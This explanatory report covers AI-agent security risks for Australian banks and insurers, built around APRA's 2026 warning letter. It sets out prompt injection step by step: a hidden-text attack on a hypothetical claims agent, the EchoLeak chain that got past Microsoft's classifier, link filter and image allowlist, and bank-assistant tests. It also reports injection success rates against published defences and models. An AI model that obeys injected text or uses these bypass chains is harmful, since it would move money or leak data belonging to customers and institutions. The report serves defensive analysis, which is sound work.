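# Security risks of AI agents and AI-generated code in regulated financial institutions

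## What APRA warned about, and the systems it concerns

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the financial soundness of Australia's banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, the companies that run the country's retirement savings funds. By APRA's count, the institutions it supervises hold $9.8 trillion in assets. On 30 April, APRA (2026) sent all of them a letter warning that their information security practices were struggling to keep pace with the threats that came with adopting artificial intelligence (AI). The letter resulted from APRA's late 2025 review of selected large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees. *Fight fire with fire APRA's AI warning* (Suljanovic, 2026), a report on a speech by Therese McCarthy Hockey, the APRA member who signed the letter, gives the number of institutions reviewed as 11.

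### The findings

APRA said it had observed five common attack pathways: prompt injection, data leakage, insecure integrations between systems, exploit injection, and autonomous agents that someone manipulates or misuses. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI model follow an attacker's instructions. Data leakage here means the escape of confidential information through an AI system that can read it. An integration lets an AI system read from or act on another system, and a badly secured one can let an attacker move between them. Exploit injection is not a standard term, and most plausibly means getting exploitable or malicious code into an institution's software. Autonomous agents carry out tasks with little human intervention, so an outsider who can steer one, or an insider who abuses one, can use whatever access it has.

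Those explanations follow ordinary usage in the field, because APRA defined none of the five. It also did not report any counts, cases or losses. By "observed", APRA may mean that it learned of real attacks on the institutions it examined, demonstrations by their own testers, or threat reports that their security teams had collected. The letter is therefore good evidence that a supervisor with a close view of large institutions takes these attacks seriously, but it is poor evidence of how often anyone attempts them and no evidence of how often they succeed.

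APRA was more specific about defences, and four of its criticisms matter most for agents and AI-written code.

Identity and access management, which controls who can log in and what they can access, had not adjusted to non-human actors such as AI agents. Institutions designed it for employees, who have a manager to approve their access and a last day on which it ends. An agent has no such manager or end date unless someone assigns them.

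The volume and speed of AI-assisted software development were straining change and release management, the checks that new code must pass before it goes live. A review process designed for the amount of code programmers could write by hand does not automatically gain capacity when they produce several times as much.

APRA also found that security testing did not fully cover the AI systems that institutions were installing or the faster attacks that AI makes possible.

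The fourth weakness was patching, the repair of known flaws in software. Institutions' timetables for patching and for correcting insecure settings did not consistently keep pace with the threat. AI adds to the pressure on these timetables because it lets attackers move faster, and because institutions that use it to search their own systems find more flaws to fix.

APRA also reported that staff used AI tools outside the approved controls. In many cases, it found, institutions relied mainly on a policy prohibiting such use or on checks after the event, and lacked technical restrictions to prevent it. The same choice arises with agents, where a written instruction to the model does not block an action the way a hard limit in the surrounding software does.

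Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to examine AI, especially agents, automated decisions and code generation. They relied on samples taken at a single point in time, a method suited to systems whose behaviour does not change. Contracts with AI suppliers often included little on audit rights, model changes or incident notification. Boards relied too much on vendors' presentations.

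In response, APRA said it expects institutions to control privileged access tightly, test AI-generated code for security, keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses, involve people in high-risk decisions, and put controls over what it called "agentic and autonomous workflows". Its letter does not describe what would count as a sufficient control over an agent.

### The rules behind the letter

The letter added no rules. In the accompanying media release, APRA said that it was not proposing additional requirements at this stage and that institutions should manage AI risks in line with its existing prudential standards, including the one on information security. But APRA threatened stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, enforcement against institutions that fail to control the risks. The legal basis for such action has to come from the existing standards.

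CPS 234 is APRA's information security standard, in force since July 2019. It binds all APRA-regulated entities, including banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, and its requirements include controls, testing and incident reporting. The companion guide, CPG 234, describes what APRA regards as good practice under the standard but creates no enforceable duties, so an institution may depart from the guide if it meets the standard another way. APRA wrote CPS 234 before today's AI agents existed, but the standard protects "information assets", a term that covers information and information technology, including software, hardware and data. It therefore applies to agents, the systems they connect to and the customer records they read.

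Institutions had trouble meeting CPS 234 well before they began using AI agents. Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA speech a time-tested approach for a new world of technological risks* (2025) summarises an October 2025 speech in which APRA member Suzanne Smith described the results of a programme of assessments against the standard. Institutions across the sector had not completely identified and classified their information assets, and did not regularly test their incident response plans. An institution that has not identified all its databases is unlikely to know every agent that can query them.

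APRA describes its framework as technology agnostic, yet it criticises institutions for treating AI as "just another technology". These positions are compatible if the duties stay the same while the means of meeting them change. On that reading, each institution has to work out for itself which of its old controls are still effective.

### What APRA has said since

APRA's later statements focus more on attackers' use of AI than on attacks against an institution's own AI. The two dangers require different defences. Criminals can use a powerful model to find flaws in a bank's website even if the bank has never installed an agent, and the remedy is largely faster patching and better recovery. Prompt injection, by contrast, threatens only institutions that use a model themselves.

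In June and July 2026, APRA and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, held nine roundtables on frontier AI, the most capable models available. More than 600 people from over 380 entities attended. APRA and ASIC's August paper, *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), is mainly about the first danger. Participants said that boards had paid closer attention after Anthropic, a US AI company, wrote about the risks of its Mythos model. They wanted institutions to get the basics right by knowing what systems they have, patching promptly, controlling identities and keeping backups that work. They also wanted boards to decide in advance who may shut a system down, because an incident may leave no time for debate. They saw AI for defence as promising but still limited.

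APRA and ASIC said little about agents. They warned of "unintended actions and outcomes from increasingly autonomous agentic systems" and, in an appendix, listed guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency. The paper does not mention prompt injection. It collects what participants said at meetings, whereas the April letter reports what a supervisor found on examination, so the paper adds urgency to the letter but little evidence about the five pathways.

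APRA's most recent statement is the November 2026 edition of its System Risk Outlook, a regular survey of dangers to the financial system. *APRA warns banks against letting mortgage rivalry erode standards* (Tchetchenian, 2026) gives the release date as 12 November. APRA said that week that the AI threat had grown and that governance had still not caught up, according to the title of Insurance Business' *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags* (2026). APRA (2026) had made the same complaint about governance in the May edition and in its April letter.

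Recamara (2026) reports in *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* that APRA also plans to model disruption caused by AI in its 2027 stress test, for the first time. Recamara adds that 80 of APRA's "top 100 service providers" are offshore, which presumably refers to the suppliers that regulated institutions depend on. Earlier in the year, the US Government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its most advanced model, just after Anthropic had extended access to selected organisations outside the United States, some of them Australian. APRA concluded that frontier AI was a supplier risk and a "sovereign access" risk as well as a cyber risk. For example, an insurer whose claims process runs on a foreign model can lose that process if access is suspended, even without a cyber attack.

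### What an agent is made of

APRA found that many institutions were already trialling or introducing AI in software engineering, claims triage, loan application processing, fraud and scam disruption, customer interaction and the generation of insights. It did not say how many of these systems were agents, which matters because an attacker who fools a system is limited to what that system can do. The attacker could make a fraud model produce a wrong score, which an employee may notice, or make an agent with access to payments send money.

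An agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of writing until it can predict, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue, and then train it further to follow instructions. The text it produces may be a reply in English, a block of code or a command for another program. On its own, the model can only produce this text, so it cannot open a file or send an email.

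The model also does not carry anything over from one step to the next by itself. Whatever it needs for the task must be in the text it receives at each step. This text, called the context, includes the institution's instructions, any documents, and the results of earlier actions.

An AI agent is a system in which an LLM chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human intervention. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query, an email or a payment. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its input, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. Programmers can read the harness line by line and test that a given rule holds every time. They cannot get the same assurance about the model, because nobody can fully predict its behaviour by inspecting it, and it may respond differently to two requests that mean the same thing.

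### A claims agent

Consider a hypothetical insurer that uses an agent to settle small home insurance claims. The agent has four tools. It can read documents that customers upload, look up policies, email customers, and approve payments of up to $2,000. Larger claims go to a human assessor. A customer now claims $1,400 for repairs after a pipe burst, and uploads the plumber's invoice. One cycle of the agent runs as follows:

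1. The harness assembles the context. At the start this holds the insurer's standing instructions, a description of each of the four tools, and the customer's claim.
2. The harness sends the context to the model. The model replies with a request to use a tool, in this case to read the invoice. The request is only text, in a format that the harness recognises.
3. The harness checks the request against its rules. If the agent may use that tool, and the values are within the limits, the harness runs the tool under the agent's own credentials.
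4. The harness adds the result, here the wording of the invoice, to the context. The next cycle begins with this longer context.

In the second cycle the model outputs a request for the customer's policy, and the harness adds the terms of cover to the context. In the third cycle it outputs a request to approve $1,400, and in the fourth a request to email the customer about the approval. On the fifth call the model writes a closing note and requests no tool, so the harness stops. The insurer has paid a claim after five model calls, without any employee looking at it.

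The harness can block a payment of $2,500 whatever the model has written, because that check just compares two numbers. The limit applies to each payment, so it caps the cost of one bad decision but not the number of bad decisions. The insurer has left the model to decide whether the pipe really burst and whether the policy covers it, which are harder questions.

The model answers them from the context, which now contains the insurer's instructions and the plumber's invoice in one stretch of text. The invoice and the customer's description of the damage are untrusted content, meaning text that an outsider can write or alter and that the agent may read. The insurer cannot keep such text away from the agent, because the agent's job is to read what customers send.

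APRA's finding about identity management applies to this small system too. The payment system records that the claims agent's account approved the $1,400 payment. The account is genuine and the amount is within its limit, but the record does not show whether the insurer's instructions or a sentence in the uploaded invoice caused the model to generate the payment request.

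## How prompt injection works against an agent with tools

The claims agent pays out after reading an invoice that a stranger may have written. The invoice may contain an instruction as well as a price, and nothing in the model reliably stops the agent from following that instruction.

### One stream of text

Older software has a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a bank's site has a search box for payees, and a careless programmer builds each command by joining fixed text to whatever the customer types. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can end the search command early and add another, such as one that lists every account.

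A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the customer's text separately as the value for the blank. The database treats whatever the customer types only as a payee name to look up, so it does not have to recognise an attack.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025) that LLMs do not separate commands from values as a database engine does. An LLM receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text, and every part of that context, including the plumber's invoice, affects which token the model predicts next. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may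 treat that line as part of its task.

Developers try to rebuild the boundary by labelling outside text as data, training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, and running filters that look for attacks. These measures can make attacks less likely to succeed. But the label is only more text in the sequence, and the priority is a tendency the model learned in training, so neither guarantees the separation of instructions from data as a parameterised query does. David C concluded that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

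He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into misusing them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that with an LLM they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage. If an institution cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he argues, the use may not suit an LLM.

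Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, likes the comparison with SQL injection more than David C does. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* explains that he chose the name because both attacks come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. He agrees with David C that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection with complete reliability. David C worries about what security staff will infer from the name. A bank can fix an SQL injection flaw completely, and if it expects to do the same with prompt injection, it will accept a filter as a fix.

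### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, for example a customer who tells an insurer's chatbot to disregard its instructions and approve a refund. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the system will read, such as a web page, an email or a PDF, and may never use the system directly.

Jailbreaking targets the restrictions that a model's maker trained into it. The user tries to get around them, often through role-play, to obtain content the model would normally refuse to produce. Willison complains that developers who confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection dismiss the latter as an embarrassment for the model vendor rather than their own problem. The techniques overlap, and some researchers use "prompt injection" for both. But a model that refuses every request for a bomb recipe may still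 forward a customer's bank statement to a stranger, because forwarding documents is an ordinary task for an office assistant.

Indirect prompt injection dates from February 2023, when *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) pointed out that people had assumed the attacker would be the person typing. Once an application fetches outside text for the model, anyone who can write that text can try to steer the model. The paper demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and test applications built for the study. When a user opened a web page with Bing's chat sidebar on, hidden text on the page could influence the model.

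Greshake and colleagues also catalogued ways of delivering the injected text. An attacker can leave it on a web page for a model to read, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it in. The text can be placed in an image or in code, or it can be a short instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They noted that an attacker might only have to state a goal and let the model work out the steps. Their demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would work.

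### An attack on the claims agent

Suppose that a policyholder's pipe really did burst, but that his policy excludes water damage. An honest $1,400 claim would fail.

He starts by adding a note to the plumber's invoice in white text on a white background. The note, written in the style of the insurer's own staff, says that an assessor has allowed the claim as an exception and that payment should go ahead. He needs a PDF editor and a customer account that lets him upload documents. He does not have to break into anything or know which model the insurer uses, though a rough idea of what the agent can do helps.

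The agent then reads the invoice. An employee looking at the page would see only the plumber's charges, but a program that extracts text from a PDF can pick up white text as well as black. The attack works only if the insurer uses such a program and doesn't compare the extracted text with the visible page.

On the next cycle, the context contains the note, the insurer's instruction to check the cover and, once the agent has looked up the policy, the exclusion. The model must choose its next step from this conflicting text. It may disregard the note or even report it. The attacker cannot control this step, and the next section gives measured success rates for it. He can keep trying by rewording the note and submitting another claim, although, as David C observes of attackers in general, such practice runs leave failures that a watchful institution could spot.

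If the model follows the note, it outputs a request to approve a $1,400 payment. The request only has to be under the $2,000 limit to pass the harness's checks, so the insurer pays $1,400 it does not owe.

An injected instruction can change what the agent does, including making it use tools that have nothing to do with the claim. A forged invoice only gives the agent false facts, to which it still applies the insurer's rules. For a single small claim, though, forgery may well be easier. The policyholder could have committed the fraud without prompt injection by forging an invoice that blamed the damage on something his policy covers, and a human assessor might have believed it too.

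For example, the note could tell the agent to look up another customer's policy and include the details in its email to the claimant. The attacker would need that customer's name or policy number, and a lookup tool that can open any policy, not just the one under claim. Restricting the agent's emails to the address on file for the claim would not help, because that address belongs to the attacker. A lookup tool that can open only the claimant's own policy would stop the theft, whatever the model wrote.

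A dishonest plumber could also add the note to an invoice that an innocent claimant then uploads, but the plumber would profit only if the insurer pays tradespeople directly or the agent can write to outside addresses.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a larger, hypothetical version in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then use the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. As with the claims agent, the logs look legitimate.

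### How data leave

APRA listed prompt injection and data leakage as separate pathways, but an attack on an agent often begins with prompt injection and ends with data leakage. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together make this theft possible: the agent can reach private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. If the institution removes any one of these, the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to give the agent instructions, or no way to get the data out.

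The claims agent meets all three conditions because it can read policy records, processes customer uploads and can send email. But the test covers only data theft. The payment for excluded water damage required untrusted content and a tool that moves money, but no private data or message to the attacker. An institution that approves agents using only this test would miss the risk of such payments.

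The outward channel is the easiest of the three to overlook, because data can leave through features that do not look like messaging. A web address can carry information after the site's name, and whoever runs the site can read it in the server's records. If an assistant's answer includes a link that ends in a customer's account number, anyone who clicks it sends the number to whoever runs the site. An image's address can send the same data without a click, because chat windows normally load images automatically.

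*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early case of the first kind. In February 2024, a researcher found that a phishing email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The attacker then needed the user to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

Tools give attackers more ways to extract data. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that an email assistant submitted users' messages to a Google Form that the attacker controlled. Blocking only suspicious websites would not have stopped this, since few companies block Google. PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes a spreadsheet agent for finance that could insert formulas that contacted outside servers without the user's approval. Ramp told PromptArmor that it had resolved the problem on 16 March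 2026.

Stolen data may never pass through the victim's network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained them. The request came from the AI provider's servers, not the user's computer, so the user's employer might not have detected it in its own monitoring. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after it was reported, and there was no evidence of victims.

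Developers have responded by restricting where agents can send data. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports that some systems now refuse to automatically fetch any web address that is not already publicly indexed. This works because an address containing freshly stolen data is almost certainly new. The Forum also discusses a rule that no agent may meet all three conditions at once, and concedes that the rule makes agents less useful. An insurer could hardly stop its claims agent from reading claims, but it has more room to limit which records the agent can open and where it can write.

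Willison counted more than a dozen products with flaws of this type between April 2023 and June 2025, and found that vendors nearly always fixed them promptly by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. This prevents that particular theft but leaves the model just as vulnerable to prompt injection.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, which also affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the case with the fullest public record. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how they got past each of Microsoft's safeguards.

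The first safeguard was a classifier, a model that screens incoming text for prompt injection. The researchers got their email past it by wording the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Such instructions are hard for any filter to detect, because ordinary business emails are also full of requests to the reader.

The email then had to get into the model's context. Copilot retrieves material that resembles the employee's question, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on common office subjects, such as parental leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. When an employee asked about one of those subjects, Copilot was likely to retrieve the email.

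The instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address belonging to the attacker. Copilot was supposed to strip outside links from its answers, but it recognised only the usual link notation and missed an alternative one. The attack still required the employee to click the link, so the researchers had the model output an image instead, which the browser would try to load automatically.

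The last obstacle was that Copilot's page allowed the browser to load images only from listed sites. The list did not include the attacker's site, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser therefore contacted Teams, which contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the request. The email also included an instruction to its reader never to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not reveal where the instructions had come from.

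Aim calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. According to Ravia, the attacker could then obtain anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched.

Microsoft scored the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 (critical) on the standard ten-point severity scale, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high), according to the public record reproduced by GCVE (2025). Both agreed that an attacker could exploit it over the network without an account or any action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality would be high. Microsoft scored it higher because it judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could also alter some data.

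Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Microsoft's full fix to May and the public announcement to 11 June. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but they had been exposed without knowing it for the roughly four months between the report and the fix.

Sources appear to disagree about whether organisations could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack, but Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a shorter question-and-answer page, says that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Both can be true if the setting arrived with the fix, and Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches introduced options of that sort.

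Microsoft, which ran the servers involved and was well placed to check, said that no customers were affected. EchoLeak therefore shows that an outsider could have stolen data from a widely used office product, not that anyone did. Aim sells protection against such attacks and has a reason to stress their novelty, but Microsoft's own severity score supports Aim's view of how serious this one was.

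A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a chain of three flaws in Copilot's enterprise search that could expose emails, meeting details, files and login codes after a user clicked one link. This time the instructions were in the link itself. The Next Web pointed out that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag it.

### Money and banking assistants in 2026

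At least one attack has cost someone money, though it did not involve a bank. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X and induced two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency worth between $150,000 and $200,000. The OECD's summary is AI-generated and gives few details, so it is better evidence that the loss occurred than of how the attack worked.

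In April 2026 the security company Blue41 published a test showing that a European bank's own assistant, which answered customers' questions about their accounts, was vulnerable too. The testers sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a false request to log in again. The message appeared in the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions, which makes it far more convincing than a phishing email. The bank's filters missed the description because it looked harmless on its own. Blue41, which sells monitoring for AI agents, argues from this case that filters are not enough. It also confirmed that the bank's eventual fix worked.

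The attacker in that test could use the assistant to deceive a customer who could make payments, so the assistant was dangerous even without a payment tool.

The second test, described in Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026), comes closest to the claims agent. The testers examined their own business bank's assistant, which could read account data and add payees. They hid white text in a PDF invoice. When a user uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee, the assistant repeated the attacker's text in its answer, and the bank's web page ran part of that text as code. The code had the same access to the bank as the logged-in user. The testers used this access only to fetch the user's email address. They judged that multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, was the only remaining barrier to emptying the account.

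The testers also put instructions in payment references, which in European transfers allow only 140 characters and exclude the symbols that web code needs. They split the text across two one-cent payments and spelled out the forbidden symbols for the model to convert back. This worked, but it is weaker evidence than the invoice attack because the user's own question in the recorded demonstration repeated some of the instructions. The testers did this to avoid sending too many suspicious payments through a live account.

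Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July, and the bank fixed it two days later by making its page display the assistant's output as plain text. The bank had at first classed it as a flaw that users could exploit only against themselves, but an attacker could send the text in an invoice or with a one-cent payment, without typing it into the chat.

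## How often prompt injection succeeds, and whether it can be eliminated

The attacks on Copilot and on two banks' assistants show that prompt injection can work, but an institution deciding whether an agent may approve payments also needs to know how often it works. Published figures differ widely, even for a single model. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, 1.4% of attacks succeeded. In another, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. The figures are compatible because the first is the success rate per attack and the second is the chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

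### What a success rate measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024), an early and widely used test, simulates settings in which an agent handles email, Slack messages, travel bookings or a bank account. It has 97 tasks that users give the agent and 27 goals that attackers pursue. The banking setting has 11 tools for the agent, 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file. One attacker goal is to have as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account.

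The tester pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as a money transfer, and hides the attack where outside text would naturally appear, such as in a file or the body of an email. After the run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this avoids relying on another LLM to judge the result. The tester can also give the agent the attacker's goal openly, as if the user wanted it. If the agent still cannot make the transfer, it failed under attack because it lacked the ability, not because it resisted. A separate score records how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, since an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

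Much of the gap between the two figures for Opus 4.5 comes from how testers count attempts. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker, one who adjusts attacks to the defence, 100 attempts in each of its web browsing environments. Of all these attacks, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. The 63% comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, which measured how often an attacker got through at least once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. A bank that compared one vendor's success rate per attack with another's rate over many attempts could not tell from them which model was safer.

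Later benchmarks use longer and less predictable tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) describes one of them, AgentDyn, in which some outside text contains instructions the agent should follow. This is realistic for an insurer, because a plumber's invoice legitimately includes instructions on which account to pay. A defence that made the agent ignore every instruction in outside text might do well on a simpler test but be useless for an insurer.

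*FinVault* (2026) is a benchmark for financial agents that lets them change its databases, so testers can see an attack's consequences. According to *FinHarness* (2026), which used it to test a safety system, FinVault has 107 attacks and 107 harmless cases across 31 scenarios in personal credit, mortgages, supply-chain finance, insurance and securities. The attacks include tampering with the values an agent passes to its tools, manipulating pledges and margins, fabricating documents, and redirecting a request to another person's private data.

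These resemble a bank's losses more than a stolen calendar entry does. But a fabricated document may deceive an agent without giving it any instruction, so a FinVault score counts ordinary fraud as well as prompt injection. *FinHarness* also ran each case only once, on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Results from that set-up are useful for comparing safety systems, but they are a poor guide to how a current model would do against a persistent attacker.

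### Defences in the model and at its input

Developers can train a model to resist injection by showing it many examples of outside text that contains instructions and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. Some also train it to rank instructions by source, so that it follows the developer's instructions when a document contradicts them. Developers hope that a model trained on enough attacks will recognise new ones.

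Marking the untrusted text takes fewer resources. In spotlighting, the harness alters or labels the text so the model can identify each passage's source, and the instructions explain the marking. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text in case the model no longer follows it.

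The third method adds a classifier without changing the main model. A classifier is a second model that can screen the main model's inputs or outputs. The Frontier Model Forum says some classifiers also examine the main model's internal activity while it runs. Classifiers are easy to install, but one strict enough to catch every attack will also hold up legitimate letters, such as a customer's request to cancel a card.

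### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Developers of such defences often reported attack success rates near zero. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew which defence they faced. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), they reported attack success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

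Their automated attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed hostile texts, ran them against the defended model, scored the results and used the best to write the next batch. In one version an LLM suggested changes to the most promising texts, and in another the researchers trained an LLM to write attacks by rewarding it for success. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand. Two of the 12 defences mainly target jailbreaks. The other ten fared as follows:

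| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% for each |
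| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the outside text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and the paper introducing MetaSecAlign reported a 2% success rate against that defence. These defences were trained on, or designed for, a particular set of attacks.

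The successful texts were often mundane. One presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Reminding the agent of the user's request does not help against this, because the agent is already trying to fulfil it. Against models trained to resist, the attacks mostly imitated instructions from the developer. One text that got past a classifier read like an office policy on record-keeping. The EchoLeak email had got past Microsoft's classifier in much the same way.

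The percentages in the table measure the success of an attacker who had a large computing budget and could revise his text many times, so they are not the odds that a single malicious invoice will work. Against the classifiers, he could also see how suspicious each draft had looked, which a bank would not show him. But the human competitors often had little feedback, and they still found successful attacks in every scenario. On a subset where the researchers compared the two, people collectively succeeded in 100% of cases and the automated search in 69%. The paper is strong evidence against trusting a low attack success rate measured on a fixed set of attacks, but it is much weaker evidence of what a fraudster could do with one customer account and a few uploads.

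Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer of defense, because they stop unsophisticated attacks. By June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models, was advising against relying on detection alone.

### Rates in 2026

Some of the most detailed figures since then come from Anthropic's system cards, the test reports it publishes with its models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on a new benchmark for indirect prompt injection. TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, and that it has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that work in many settings. It replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score.

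Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the results. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

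Single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that developers can greatly reduce the risk, and that a bank's choice of model is partly a security decision. However, Anthropic helped design the test, which may have favoured its models. The attacks also appear to come from a fixed collection, and Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive attackers can succeed far more often than such tests indicate.

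Anthropic has also tested with adaptive attackers, and the results depended heavily on the agent's task. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards on. The coding result is therefore a poor guide to the risk of an agent that operates a claims system through its screen.

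In May, VentureBeat reported that single prompt injection attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. Both rates are higher than the zero for Opus 4.6. The later model may have been more vulnerable or the test may have been harder, but these numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

Professional attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 about 31% of the time when it browsed the web without safeguards, in 129 environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. Two months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is the strongest result any developer has reported, but it comes from Anthropic's own software and may partly reflect safeguards that a bank building its own agent would not have. Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, attackers could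 still succeed in about 2% of similar ones.

Anthropic has released newer models since, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A bank cannot assume that a rate measured on one model applies to its successor.

### Repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt protects an institution only if attackers make few attempts. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the odds of another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

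1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts are independent and each succeeds 0.5% of the time, the single-attempt rate for Opus 4.8, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, the chance is 33%, and the attacker needs about 500 attempts to reach 63%. Reducing the rate proportionately increases the number of attempts an attacker needs, but a persistent attacker can still succeed.

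Here n is the number of hostile documents only. If the insurer's claims agent reads 50,000 uploads a year and one in a thousand contains an attack, n is 50, and the chance of at least one success that year is about 10% at the 0.2% success rate. The insurer can count the uploads but has to guess how many contain attacks, and that number will grow if criminals hear that the attacks work.

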